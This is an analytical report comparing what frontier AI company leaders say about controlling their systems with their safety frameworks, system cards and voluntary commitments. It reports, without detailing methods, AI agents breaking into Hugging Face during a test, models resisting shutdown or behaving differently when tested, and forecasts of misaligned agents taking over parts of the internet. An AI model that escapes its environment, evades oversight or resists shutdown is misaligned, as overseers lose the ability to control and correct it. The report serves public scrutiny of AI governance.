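# What AI company leaders say about controlling their systems, and how it compares with their published safety practice

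## Control claims and the documents they can be checked against

Leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, regularly say in public whether people can control those models and what should happen if they cannot. The same companies publish rules for handling dangerous models, reports on pre-release tests, and accounts of things that went wrong, so anyone can compare the statements with the documents. A fair comparison takes some care because "control" has several meanings and checking a forecast requires different evidence than checking a promise.

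Most of the material comes from six companies. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, speak for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, speaks for Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, and Mustafa Suleyman for Microsoft AI, the Microsoft division that builds models. There is less material from Mistral in France and from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai in China. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, sent a survey to nine developers for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison. Of the four French and Chinese companies, only Z.ai replied.

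Some statements come from people other than chief executives. A general counsel spoke for Google DeepMind at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI, and an outside safety adviser spoke for xAI. Other statements have no named author. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI published a September 2026 post on its safety problems under the company's byline. Readers can reasonably hold a company to such a text, which is stronger evidence of company policy than a chief executive's post on social media.

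### Control, alignment and loss of control

Control is people's ability to direct, correct, restrict or stop an AI system, whatever the system is inclined to do. Alignment is the degree to which a model's own aims and behaviour match what its developers intend. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. An aligned car infers that the passenger probably needs a restroom and pulls over at the first rest stop. Most passengers would prefer the aligned car, but it would act on its guess instead of the order even if the passenger had a good reason to stop on that exact spot.

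*Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, distinguishes alignment, which concerns a system's default behaviour, from controllability, which concerns whether a deployed system stays subject to explicit authority when that default proves insufficient, contested or unsafe. Engineers need both because they address different failures. Controllability requires permission boundaries that hold over time and a means to block, redirect, pause or end a task. It also has drawbacks, since a clumsy control layer can make a useful system brittle, and somebody has to decide who may override the system.

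Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt define the distinction mathematically in *Human Control* (2023). They call a system "shutdown aligned" if it shuts down whenever it needs to, and "shutdown instructable" if, roughly, it does so by following its overseer's instructions. They prove that every shutdown instructable system is also shutdown aligned. For the converse, they prove only that a shutdown aligned system with four further properties is instructable in a weaker sense. A system can therefore shut down whenever it needs to without being one that people can reliably switch off.

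A badly aligned model can still be under control, for instance on an isolated computer with close monitoring and a working off switch. Control is harder when a system can defeat such measures. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction, including shutdown and changes to its goals, even where it has incentives to resist. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), it is still an open research question whether anyone can build corrigibility into a system capable enough to resist. Some company leaders also distinguish alignment from control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman allow that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control. Suleyman (2025) names "contained" and "value-aligned" as separate aims for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people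 in nearly all intellectual work.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but published definitions differ on how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Under the looser definition in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), even a chatbot that gets around a guardrail technically counts. For *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues looked in writing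 on AI and in other safety-critical industries for a common, workable definition and did not find one.

Whether a leader's statement is true can depend on the definition of losing control. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools) leaves its test environment and engineers shut it down an hour later. If an executive then says the company has never lost control of a model, the statement is true by the International AI Safety Report's definition but false by the loosest one.

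Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, observe that most authors worry about losing control of the AI, while people care about control of outcomes, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they treat it as a matter of degree that depends on who is in control and at what level. On their account, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, without any AI gaining control. The title of Altman and Brockman's article is about control of the future, which is an outcome, whereas a test of whether a model obeys a shutdown command is about control of a system. A company could pass every such test and still leave open whether people will control the outcomes they care about.

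### What the companies publish, and where the practice came from

Much of today's disclosure grew out of voluntary commitments. On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The policy archive AGORA holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies' promises included testing models before release, partly with independent experts; protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and reporting publicly on what their models can and cannot do. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

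In the full text, which OpenAI republished, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

OpenAI's October 2023 document *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), archived by AGORA, describes the company's progress on these promises and its development of a Preparedness Framework. Seven months later, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of their own. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which included all six of the main companies as well as Mistral and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety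 Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed by February 2025.

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking what a model can do to the protections it must have. The Seoul text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits a company to setting thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explaining how it chose them. The company also describes the safeguards that will keep risk below those thresholds and the steps it will take if a model reaches one. If no safeguard suffices, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, which matters to outsiders because a promise tied to a vague threshold is nearly impossible to break. A framework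 is evidence of what a company has promised to do, but not of how any particular model behaves.

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. The 2023 White House text required such a report for every significant new public release within its scope. The report had to cover the safety evaluations, the performance limits that affect appropriate use, the model's effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Companies could leave out results on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. A system card describes one model at one date, and the company has usually decided to release the model by the time it publishes the card.

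An incident report describes a past event: what the system did, what it affected, how the company found out and what it changed afterwards. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text required companies to publish such reports. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues, says that a later law, California's Senate Bill 53, lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. Incident reports are particularly valuable as evidence because nobody designed the event as a test. However, a company can only report an event it notices, and a report to a regulator does not necessarily reach the public.

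### Four kinds of statement

Leaders' statements about control come in four kinds: claims about present systems, predictions about future ones, promises, and demands on others. Two kinds often appear in the same paragraph. OpenAI, for example, has written that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors without human help, "is not happening today". This claim about the present can be checked against test results and incidents, and one well-documented counterexample would refute it. The next sentence, "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", is about what ought to happen, so test results can't refute it.

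Some claims about control are predictions about systems that nobody has built. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* predicts that people would have to contain and align a superintelligence continually, "in perpetuity", because it could keep improving itself. Tests on current models are only indirect evidence for such predictions. Readers can ask for an argument and, as a particular system comes closer, a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that some experts found loss of control implausible and others thought it likely. They wrote that the scenarios people usually discuss require future systems to have the capabilities to undermine control and to use them. Researchers can look for early signs of each. Company leaders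 see unreleased models before anyone else does, which gives them some advantage in judging those signs, but they cannot observe models that do not exist, so a chief executive's confident forecast, in either direction, is only about as credible as the reasons given for it.

Checking a promise requires its exact text and a record of whether it was kept, which can take time to appear. At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The three may have given access later, but the example shows why a company's agreement to do something is poor evidence that it does it.

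In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train AI systems unless they could make a strong case that the systems would remain under human control (The Tribune, *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). To see whether OpenAI acted on this position, one would check whether it had made such a case for the models it was then training, and whether its lobbyists were asking legislators to require one from every developer.

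In a much-quoted sentence from *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, OpenAI calls it obvious that "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly. This is a norm for the whole field, including OpenAI, and it treats alignment and control as separate requirements, both of which a developer must meet. OpenAI admits at the end of the sentence that "this requires more technical work." It never claims that it can align and control a superintelligence, so a disobedient model from 2025 does not contradict its statement.

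OpenAI had already made this admission in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which called the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe "an open research question". In September 2026, Fortune reported that the company had again acknowledged gaps in its knowledge. The company can fairly be asked how much of the missing work it has done. The norm forbids deployment but does not cover training or internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it. Altman's demand at the United Nations did cover training. The 2025 text also gives no test for deciding when a system has become superintelligent or when control is robust enough, so no one could show that a developer close to violating the norm had actually done so.

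### Rules for a fair comparison

Statements should be compared with documents from the same period. The Seoul text lets companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly, so a statement from 2024 should be checked against the framework in force in 2024. If the company later weakens its rules, that is evidence about the later decision. Dates also matter for outside assessments. The evidence behind the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index ends on 3 June, so it can't be used to check what executives said that autumn.

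A claim and the document it is checked against should also concern the same system. In the November 2025 post, OpenAI warned about superintelligence and, a few paragraphs later, asked for minimal additional regulation of AI at around the then-current level of capability. The two passages are about different systems, and a company can consistently want light rules for one and strict conditions for the other, even if the passages look hypocritical when quoted side by side. The fair objection is the narrower one that this position depends on somebody recognising the point at which the strict conditions begin.

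Paraphrase can easily change the strength of a claim. Suleyman describes a contained, value-aligned superintelligence as a goal, and it would be wrong to report him as saying that Microsoft knows how to build one. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI as saying that it "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. This is a strongly worded preference, and it becomes a promise only when a framework states the conditions under which the company would stop.

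Finally, a company may follow a practice that its documents don't mention. Both sets of voluntary commitments let companies withhold some information. The Seoul text allows this where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. The Future of Life Institute concedes that, because companies control what they disclose, its reviewers struggle to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company reports are truthful, so a document that describes a practice doesn't prove that the company follows it. An omission matters more where a company had promised to publish the information. Zhipu.ai undertook in Seoul to publish a safety framework by early 2025, and in July 2026 the institute reported that Z.ai still had none. Z.ai may well have internal rules, but it had not kept its promise to publish them.

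## What company leaders say about whether advanced AI can be controlled

In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of leading figures signed it, according to Grant in *Britain Altman AI*. The heads of these three companies have therefore warned publicly for more than three years that AI could be disastrous. They have been less consistent about whether people can prevent this, and Altman's position in particular has changed a lot since 2024. No leader claims, in the statements below, to know how to control a superintelligence.

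### Altman's changing position

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in December 2024, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Altman whether anyone would work out how to avoid the existential threats from superintelligent systems. Altman said he had faith in researchers: "I assume that they're going to figure that out" (Morrow, 2024, *Sam Altman, AI’s biggest star, sure hopes someone figures out how not*). He called himself a little too optimistic by nature and added that deep learning, the technique behind current models, could help. Morrow complained that this was a lot of assuming. Her complaint was fair, because Altman gave no reason for his forecast beyond the researchers' talent and the usefulness of their tools.

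In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp and makes 3 bold*. He proposed solving the alignment problem and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. The plan depends on solving alignment, which OpenAI still described as unfinished five months later. Das (2025) reported in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that by then the company was also asking whether the field should slow down to study systems capable of recursive self-improvement.

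At India's AI summit in February 2026, Altman said that major unknowns remained about how superintelligent systems could reshape governments and global security, according to Kumaresan's summary in *Sam Altman Urges Caution On Superintelligent AI* (2026). His tone hardened that September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. He told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". On 14 September he said AI progress could go very wrong in two ways: people could lose control of the future to AI, or power could become too concentrated. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports that he called the loss of control unacceptable.

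He took both warnings to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. He argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also said that OpenAI wanted to avoid both "blind optimism" and "doomerism" (The Journal, *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*). In October he said he would accept "some bad things", such as hacks and scams, in exchange for the benefits of AI, but not "a serious loss of control to AI" (The Daily Beast, *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*).

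By early November Altman had written, in a post quoted by The Tribune, that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress". In 2024 he had treated control as a technical problem that researchers would probably solve while development continued. Two years later he was saying that development should wait if they had not solved it. OpenAI's policy had changed in the same direction, and the company wrote in September that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of progress.

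### Amodei and his colleagues

Anthropic's leaders have expressed doubt about control for longer and more steadily. In July 2023, co-founder Jack Clark told the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI that the few big companies leading AI development could not be trusted to guarantee the safety of systems that nobody yet understood (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). In a later essay, he compared AI to "something grown" rather than made, and said that companies still did not fully understand what they were growing (quoted in Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*).

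In "The Adolescence of Technology", published in January 2026, Amodei argued that AI systems had already proved unpredictable and hard to control, but he rejected the view that catastrophe was inevitable. The essay also covers dangers that come from people. Amodei said in a post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, that it has a section on AI-driven tyranny and discusses the possibility of an AI company usurping power.

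In September, Amodei made a more specific forecast in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower development. He warned that a more capable group of misaligned agents could take over large parts of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Rai, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*). Few leaders give dates for their predictions about control. Even this one is hard to refute, because Amodei said only that a takeover could happen, so a year without one wouldn't prove him wrong.

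Amodei warned the Security Council by video later that month of "model capabilities accelerating beyond developers' ability to control them", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He also said in the speech that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing such risks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, was blunter in a September message quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*: "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

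### Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft

Hassabis's most recent warnings are about what AI agents may do soon. At a summit in Dublin in October 2026, he described the year's hacking incidents as early warning shots, Rai reports. He thought that current systems could not yet cause as much damage as might become possible in the coming years, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments did not strengthen their security. This forecast is about computer security. Even if stronger security prevented those incidents, people could still be unable to control a superintelligence.

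Musk has long been the most fatalistic of the group. For more than a decade he has said that once superintelligence arrives, people will be "like pet Labradors", and he repeated the line in autumn 2026, according to NDTV Profit. He also backs technology that would boost the human brain with machine computation, so that people keep some advantage. NDTV Profit reads his position as a warning about human standing, and it would be unfair to present it as support for handing control to AI. Still, the comparison implies that people would no longer be in charge and that their welfare would depend mainly on how the AI treated them.

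Microsoft's executives have focused more on rules. Suleyman said in November that enforceable rules mattered more than predicting when superintelligence would arrive, according to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society’s Future* (2026). The company is drafting a code that would forbid its systems from resisting interruption or shutdown, avoiding oversight, or behaving differently when they detect a test. A very capable model might not comply with such a code.

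### The sceptics and the quieter companies

Zuckerberg has said comparatively little about control, although he wrote in a July 2025 policy paper that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves. According to The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI, signals caution on open source*, he added that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about them and careful about which models to release openly. He did not say how likely the risk was or whether anyone could manage it.

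In June 2023 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the BBC that fears of AI taking over the world were ridiculous. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start his own company, so his later remarks are his own, although EconoTimes still gives him the Meta title. In November 2026 he pointed to the weaknesses of self-driving cars and robots and said that current systems failed at many routine tasks that children can handle. This is a serious argument against predictions that superintelligence is about to arrive, but much weaker evidence on whether people could control such a system once it existed, because a model does not need a child's range of abilities to break into a computer network.

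In April 2024 Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in it. The Future of Life Institute wrote in July 2026 that Mistral's leadership consistently plays down the risks of the most advanced models, sometimes dismisses them, and has set out no strategy for control. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has little reason to write such a strategy, but that reasoning fails if superintelligence does arrive.

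Leaders of the Chinese developers have said less publicly about whether advanced AI can be controlled. The clearest evidence of their views comes from the chief executive of Z.ai, who in late 2025 signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is controllable and has public support (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments and Show Structural*). His signature suggests he did not think developers could already control a superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless faulted Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in 2026 for leaving the long-term problem entirely to government guidance. At the White House in September 2026, President Xi said that China and the United States shared a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

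### The exchange of November 2026

Altman returned to the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, this time with Brockman. He said that people increasingly talked about gradually handing over control to AI, and that he and Brockman both thought this was a terrible idea, according to Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман предупреди за опасността AI да поеме контрола над бъдещето на*. Both wanted to prevent a handover but disagreed about how. Altman said he did not want to be a Labrador, an image familiar from Musk, according to Business Today. Earlier that month, he had imagined AI companies offering a cure for cancer in exchange for people's control over the future, and called this "a terrible sales pitch", The Straits Times reported.

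Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on X. A mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for 167 years. According to The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, the proof had passed several important computer checks, and independent mathematicians thought it almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is far less demanding than proving the Riemann hypothesis, so models will probably automate it and then improve themselves. Progress in nearly every field could then become too fast for people to understand or monitor.

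He therefore found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and equally hard to imagine them controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*).

The step from mathematics to AI research is the weakest part of Wang's argument. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, but researchers have to test a new training method in slow and expensive experiments. Wang listed experimentation and specialist know-how among the gaps that remain. His conclusions are about "unconstrained" self-improvement, and they leave open whether people could control it under tight limits. He called for the whole industry to leave its "default path" but, as The Free Press Journal noted, did not say whether Meta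 was on it. In a follow-up post he wrote that "this path is not inevitable" and cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as evidence of its care, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang, Says Next Year's Choices Will* (2026).

EconoTimes described the difference between Altman and Wang as one of consent and ability: Altman wanted people to refuse to hand over control, while Wang feared that they would become unable to steer the systems. A law or company rule can forbid a deliberate handover, but it can't help people who have already lost the ability to intervene. Preventing that loss would require better methods of control or limits on the systems themselves.

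The summary oversimplifies Altman's position, though. In a podcast interview reported by TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* on 5 November, he warned that people might "intentionally or accidentally" cede control to far more capable systems and be unable to recover it. On 30 November he wrote that AI systems vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By then he and Wang were making much the same prediction.

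Amodei joined the argument because of a 25 November Axios report, which cited unnamed sources as saying that people inside Anthropic commonly believed humanity should one day surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. The evidence included an Anthropic slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up. An old slide and anonymous accounts are modest evidence about a company's present policy. However, the belief is not confined to Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that the idea of a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some of them thought it was good, so many who hold the view are predicting an outcome they dislike.

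Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. NDTV Profit carries the full post. He compared government by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. He wrote that even if they were right, a society should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same argument applies to AI.

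He then distinguished political authority from delegated work, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a whole piece of software. He called his view of delegating such work "mixed". More automation could save many lives, but people could also lose their jobs too quickly, and some would prefer to do certain things themselves. He said researchers who used AI for alignment work might be unable to trust the results, and using AI "too autonomously" to build its successors might make AI improve faster than people could control or adjust to. He repeated that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

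Amodei's distinction between using AI for practical work and giving it political power is consistent with one of the older quotations that The Straits Times set against him. In a New York Times interview in February 2026, he had said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". A hospital can let a machine adjust a drug dose without giving it any political power. It is less clear how the distinction applies to his late-2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around. Amodei was forecasting this outcome and did not endorse it, but a boss who gives orders has authority even outside government. Courts, central banks, police forces and the management of large companies fall somewhere between medical work and political rule. If officials delegate enough of the work in such places, they may keep the formal power to decide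 while losing the knowledge they would need to use it.

*Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, an Obsolete article by a critic of the whole industry, argues that Anthropic's promise of democratic control begins too late, because a democratic process would start by asking whether to build such systems at all. Amodei had told CBS in September that he could imagine a combination of elected governments exercising "some kind of joint governance" over the technology, though he hesitated over handing the company to them.

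He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. On the main question, however, the three men agreed that AI should not be given authority over society and that it might escape human control if it improved itself without limits. The table lists their statements alongside those of the other leaders.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Kind of claim | Reported by |
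|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | December 2024 | Researchers will work out how to avoid the threat from superintelligence | Prediction | Morrow |
| Altman | 23 September 2026 | No company should train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control | Demand on all developers | Stanciuc |
| Altman | 18 November 2026 | A gradual handover of control to AI is a terrible idea | Demand on everyone | Dir.bg |
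| Amodei | 23 September 2026 | Capabilities may outrun developers' ability to control them | Prediction | Yeni Şafak |
| Amodei | 23 September 2026 | Anthropic will slow down "as much as necessary" | Promise | The Journal |
| Amodei | 25 November 2026 | Claude could not safely build its successors without meaningful supervision | Prediction | NDTV Profit |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Without stronger security, major incidents could come as early as 2027 | Prediction | Rai |
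| Musk | Autumn 2026, and for over a decade before | People will be "like pet Labradors" | Prediction | NDTV Profit |
| Wang | 22 November 2026 | Control over unconstrained self-improvement is hard to imagine | Prediction | TheWrap |
| Zuckerberg | July 2025 | Superintelligence will raise "novel safety concerns" | Prediction | The Decoder |
| LeCun, after leaving Meta | November 2026 | Current systems fail at many routine tasks | Claim about present systems | EconoTimes |
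| Chief executive of Z.ai | Late 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is controllable | Demand on all developers | Cumming |

Only LeCun's claim is about systems that exist now, and it concerns their competence.

### What Anthropic told its investors

A week before Amodei's post, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Its filing for that sale is a different kind of evidence from the post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors in the United States can sue a company over an untrue or misleading statement of material fact in the document that registers its shares, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. A chief executive's post on X can also lead to legal trouble, but lawyers rarely check posts as thoroughly as a prospectus.

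Anthropic wrote in the filing that every new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next". According to EconoTimes, Anthropic called this process a "closed loop" in the filing, and a measure from November showed that the company was producing new models at twice its historical rate. The Straits Times reported that Claude had produced more than 90% of the September contributions to the company's code. The company had put the share at more than 80% in June.

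Anthropic thus told investors that it was already running a supervised version of the process that Amodei considers dangerous without supervision. The two statements are compatible, because people can review code that a model has written. The share of code written by the model does not measure how well they review it, and they may find review harder as the volume grows and the pace doubles. Amodei did not say when supervision would stop being meaningful, which is what an investor worried about control would most want to know.

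A company has good legal reasons to list every risk it can think of in a prospectus, since investors cannot easily sue over a danger it disclosed. A warning that AI might escape control would therefore be weak evidence that executives expect it to. A factual description of how the company builds its models is much stronger evidence of its actual practice, because an error there could lead to an expensive lawsuit.

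### Probabilities of catastrophe and Russell's standard

Some leaders have estimated the risk numerically. In October 2023 Amodei said on investor Logan Bartlett's podcast that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. He included misuse by people and conflict between states as well as failures of the AI itself, so this is not an estimate of the chance of losing control alone. His often-quoted figure of 25% comes from an Axios event in September 2025, where he was describing the chance of things going really badly. Musk said in March 2024 that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10% or 20%. Hassabis has declined to give a number, though he told podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the risk was above zero and probably not negligible.

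Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is one of the experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. Cumming quotes him asking for proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he says is in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. He complains that company leaders admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three, and that "they can neither justify nor improve those numbers". He does not say which leader gave which figure.

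It is tempting to divide one in ten by one in a hundred million and announce that AI is ten million times too dangerous. That would be a mistake, because Russell's standard is a rate per year, while the leaders' figures cover a whole future of unstated length. To compare them, one has to assume a period. If the risk *h* is the same in every year, the total risk *P* over *T* years is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*, and so *h* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

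The next table gives the yearly risk for two periods and, in brackets, how many times it exceeds Russell's limit.

| Total risk | Yearly risk if spread over 10 years | Yearly risk if spread over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 1.05% (about 1 million times) | 0.105% (about 105,000 times) |
| One in five | 2.2% (about 2.2 million times) | 0.22% (about 223,000 times) |
| One in three | 4.0% (about 4 million times) | 0.40% (about 405,000 times) |

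The choice of period alone changes the answer about tenfold. The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also doubtful. If nearly all the danger falls in the year when a company first runs a superintelligence, a total risk of one in ten would mean a risk of nearly one in ten in that year, and the factor of ten million would be right for that year alone. Or a leader who says 10% may be unsure whether alignment methods will work at all. Each safe year with highly capable systems would then be some evidence that the methods work, and the yearly risk would fall.

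The figures also describe different events, since Russell's standard covers loss of control and Amodei's estimate includes war and misuse. They come from different kinds of reasoning, too. Engineers calculate a reactor's failure rate from data on pumps, valves and operators, so they can calculate how much replacing a part would lower it. No leader has published a comparable calculation for the 10% or 25% estimates, which are personal degrees of belief. It is hard to say what a company would have to do to lower one from 25% to 24%.

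Russell's number is also open to question. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has commonly used a benchmark of about one in ten thousand per reactor per year for damage to a reactor's core, which is ten thousand times looser than his. A damaged core need not kill anyone, so a much stricter limit for losing control of AI is easy to defend, but his figure is not the ordinary reactor rule. His conclusion still holds under the looser benchmark, because the smallest yearly risk in the table, 0.105%, is about ten times that benchmark.

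An estimate is more useful when it comes with a period and a definition, because people can later check whether the event happened. Rai reports that researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. Even with practical precautions, the experts gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, or about 2.5% a year if the risk is constant. The researchers defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. This estimate is for misuse, with a threshold far below extinction, so it cannot be used as the probability of losing control of AI.

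Altman's position at the Security Council avoids the question of how much catastrophic risk is acceptable by ruling out any. Taken literally, this standard is stricter than Russell's, and no developer could meet it, since no test can show that a risk is zero. Altman also asks for a strong case that a model will remain under human control. A company could try to meet that demand, but deciding how strong the case must be again requires a judgment about probability. Leaders who give a number, such as 25%, deserve some credit because outsiders can at least dispute it.

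### Whether these leaders are still confident

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute contrasted "reassuring public messaging" by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct. The institute had gathered its evidence before the Hugging Face break-in. The description fits the December 2024 remarks of OpenAI's Altman quite well, but not what he said about superintelligence in the autumn of 2026. It fits Musk's comments about pet Labradors even less, and it doesn't fit Hassabis, who was predicting serious incidents within about a year. Amodei had never been reassuring on the subject, and by late November Wang was as worried as any of them. LeCun and Mensch were calmer at the end of the year, mainly because they doubt that the dangerous systems are close.

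These leaders still express some confidence, but now it is about their own companies. Amodei told the Security Council that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make sure each system it released was safe. Altman was even more emphatic in September at Dreamforce, a software conference. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in "obviously a terrifying incident" and agreed that people were right to fear companies gaining too much power. He also said he was "very confident" of getting AI right, and that the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. Nobody can yet check whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, but a company's past decisions about its own models are on record.

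## How safety frameworks turn a promise of control into rules

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published one that December. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI now have frameworks too. All five share a basic outline in which the company names a risk, sets a capability threshold for it, tests the model, applies safeguards and decides whether to release it.

Companies revise these documents often, so the version matters. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company was still using that version's definition of the most dangerous level of cyber capability almost word for word.

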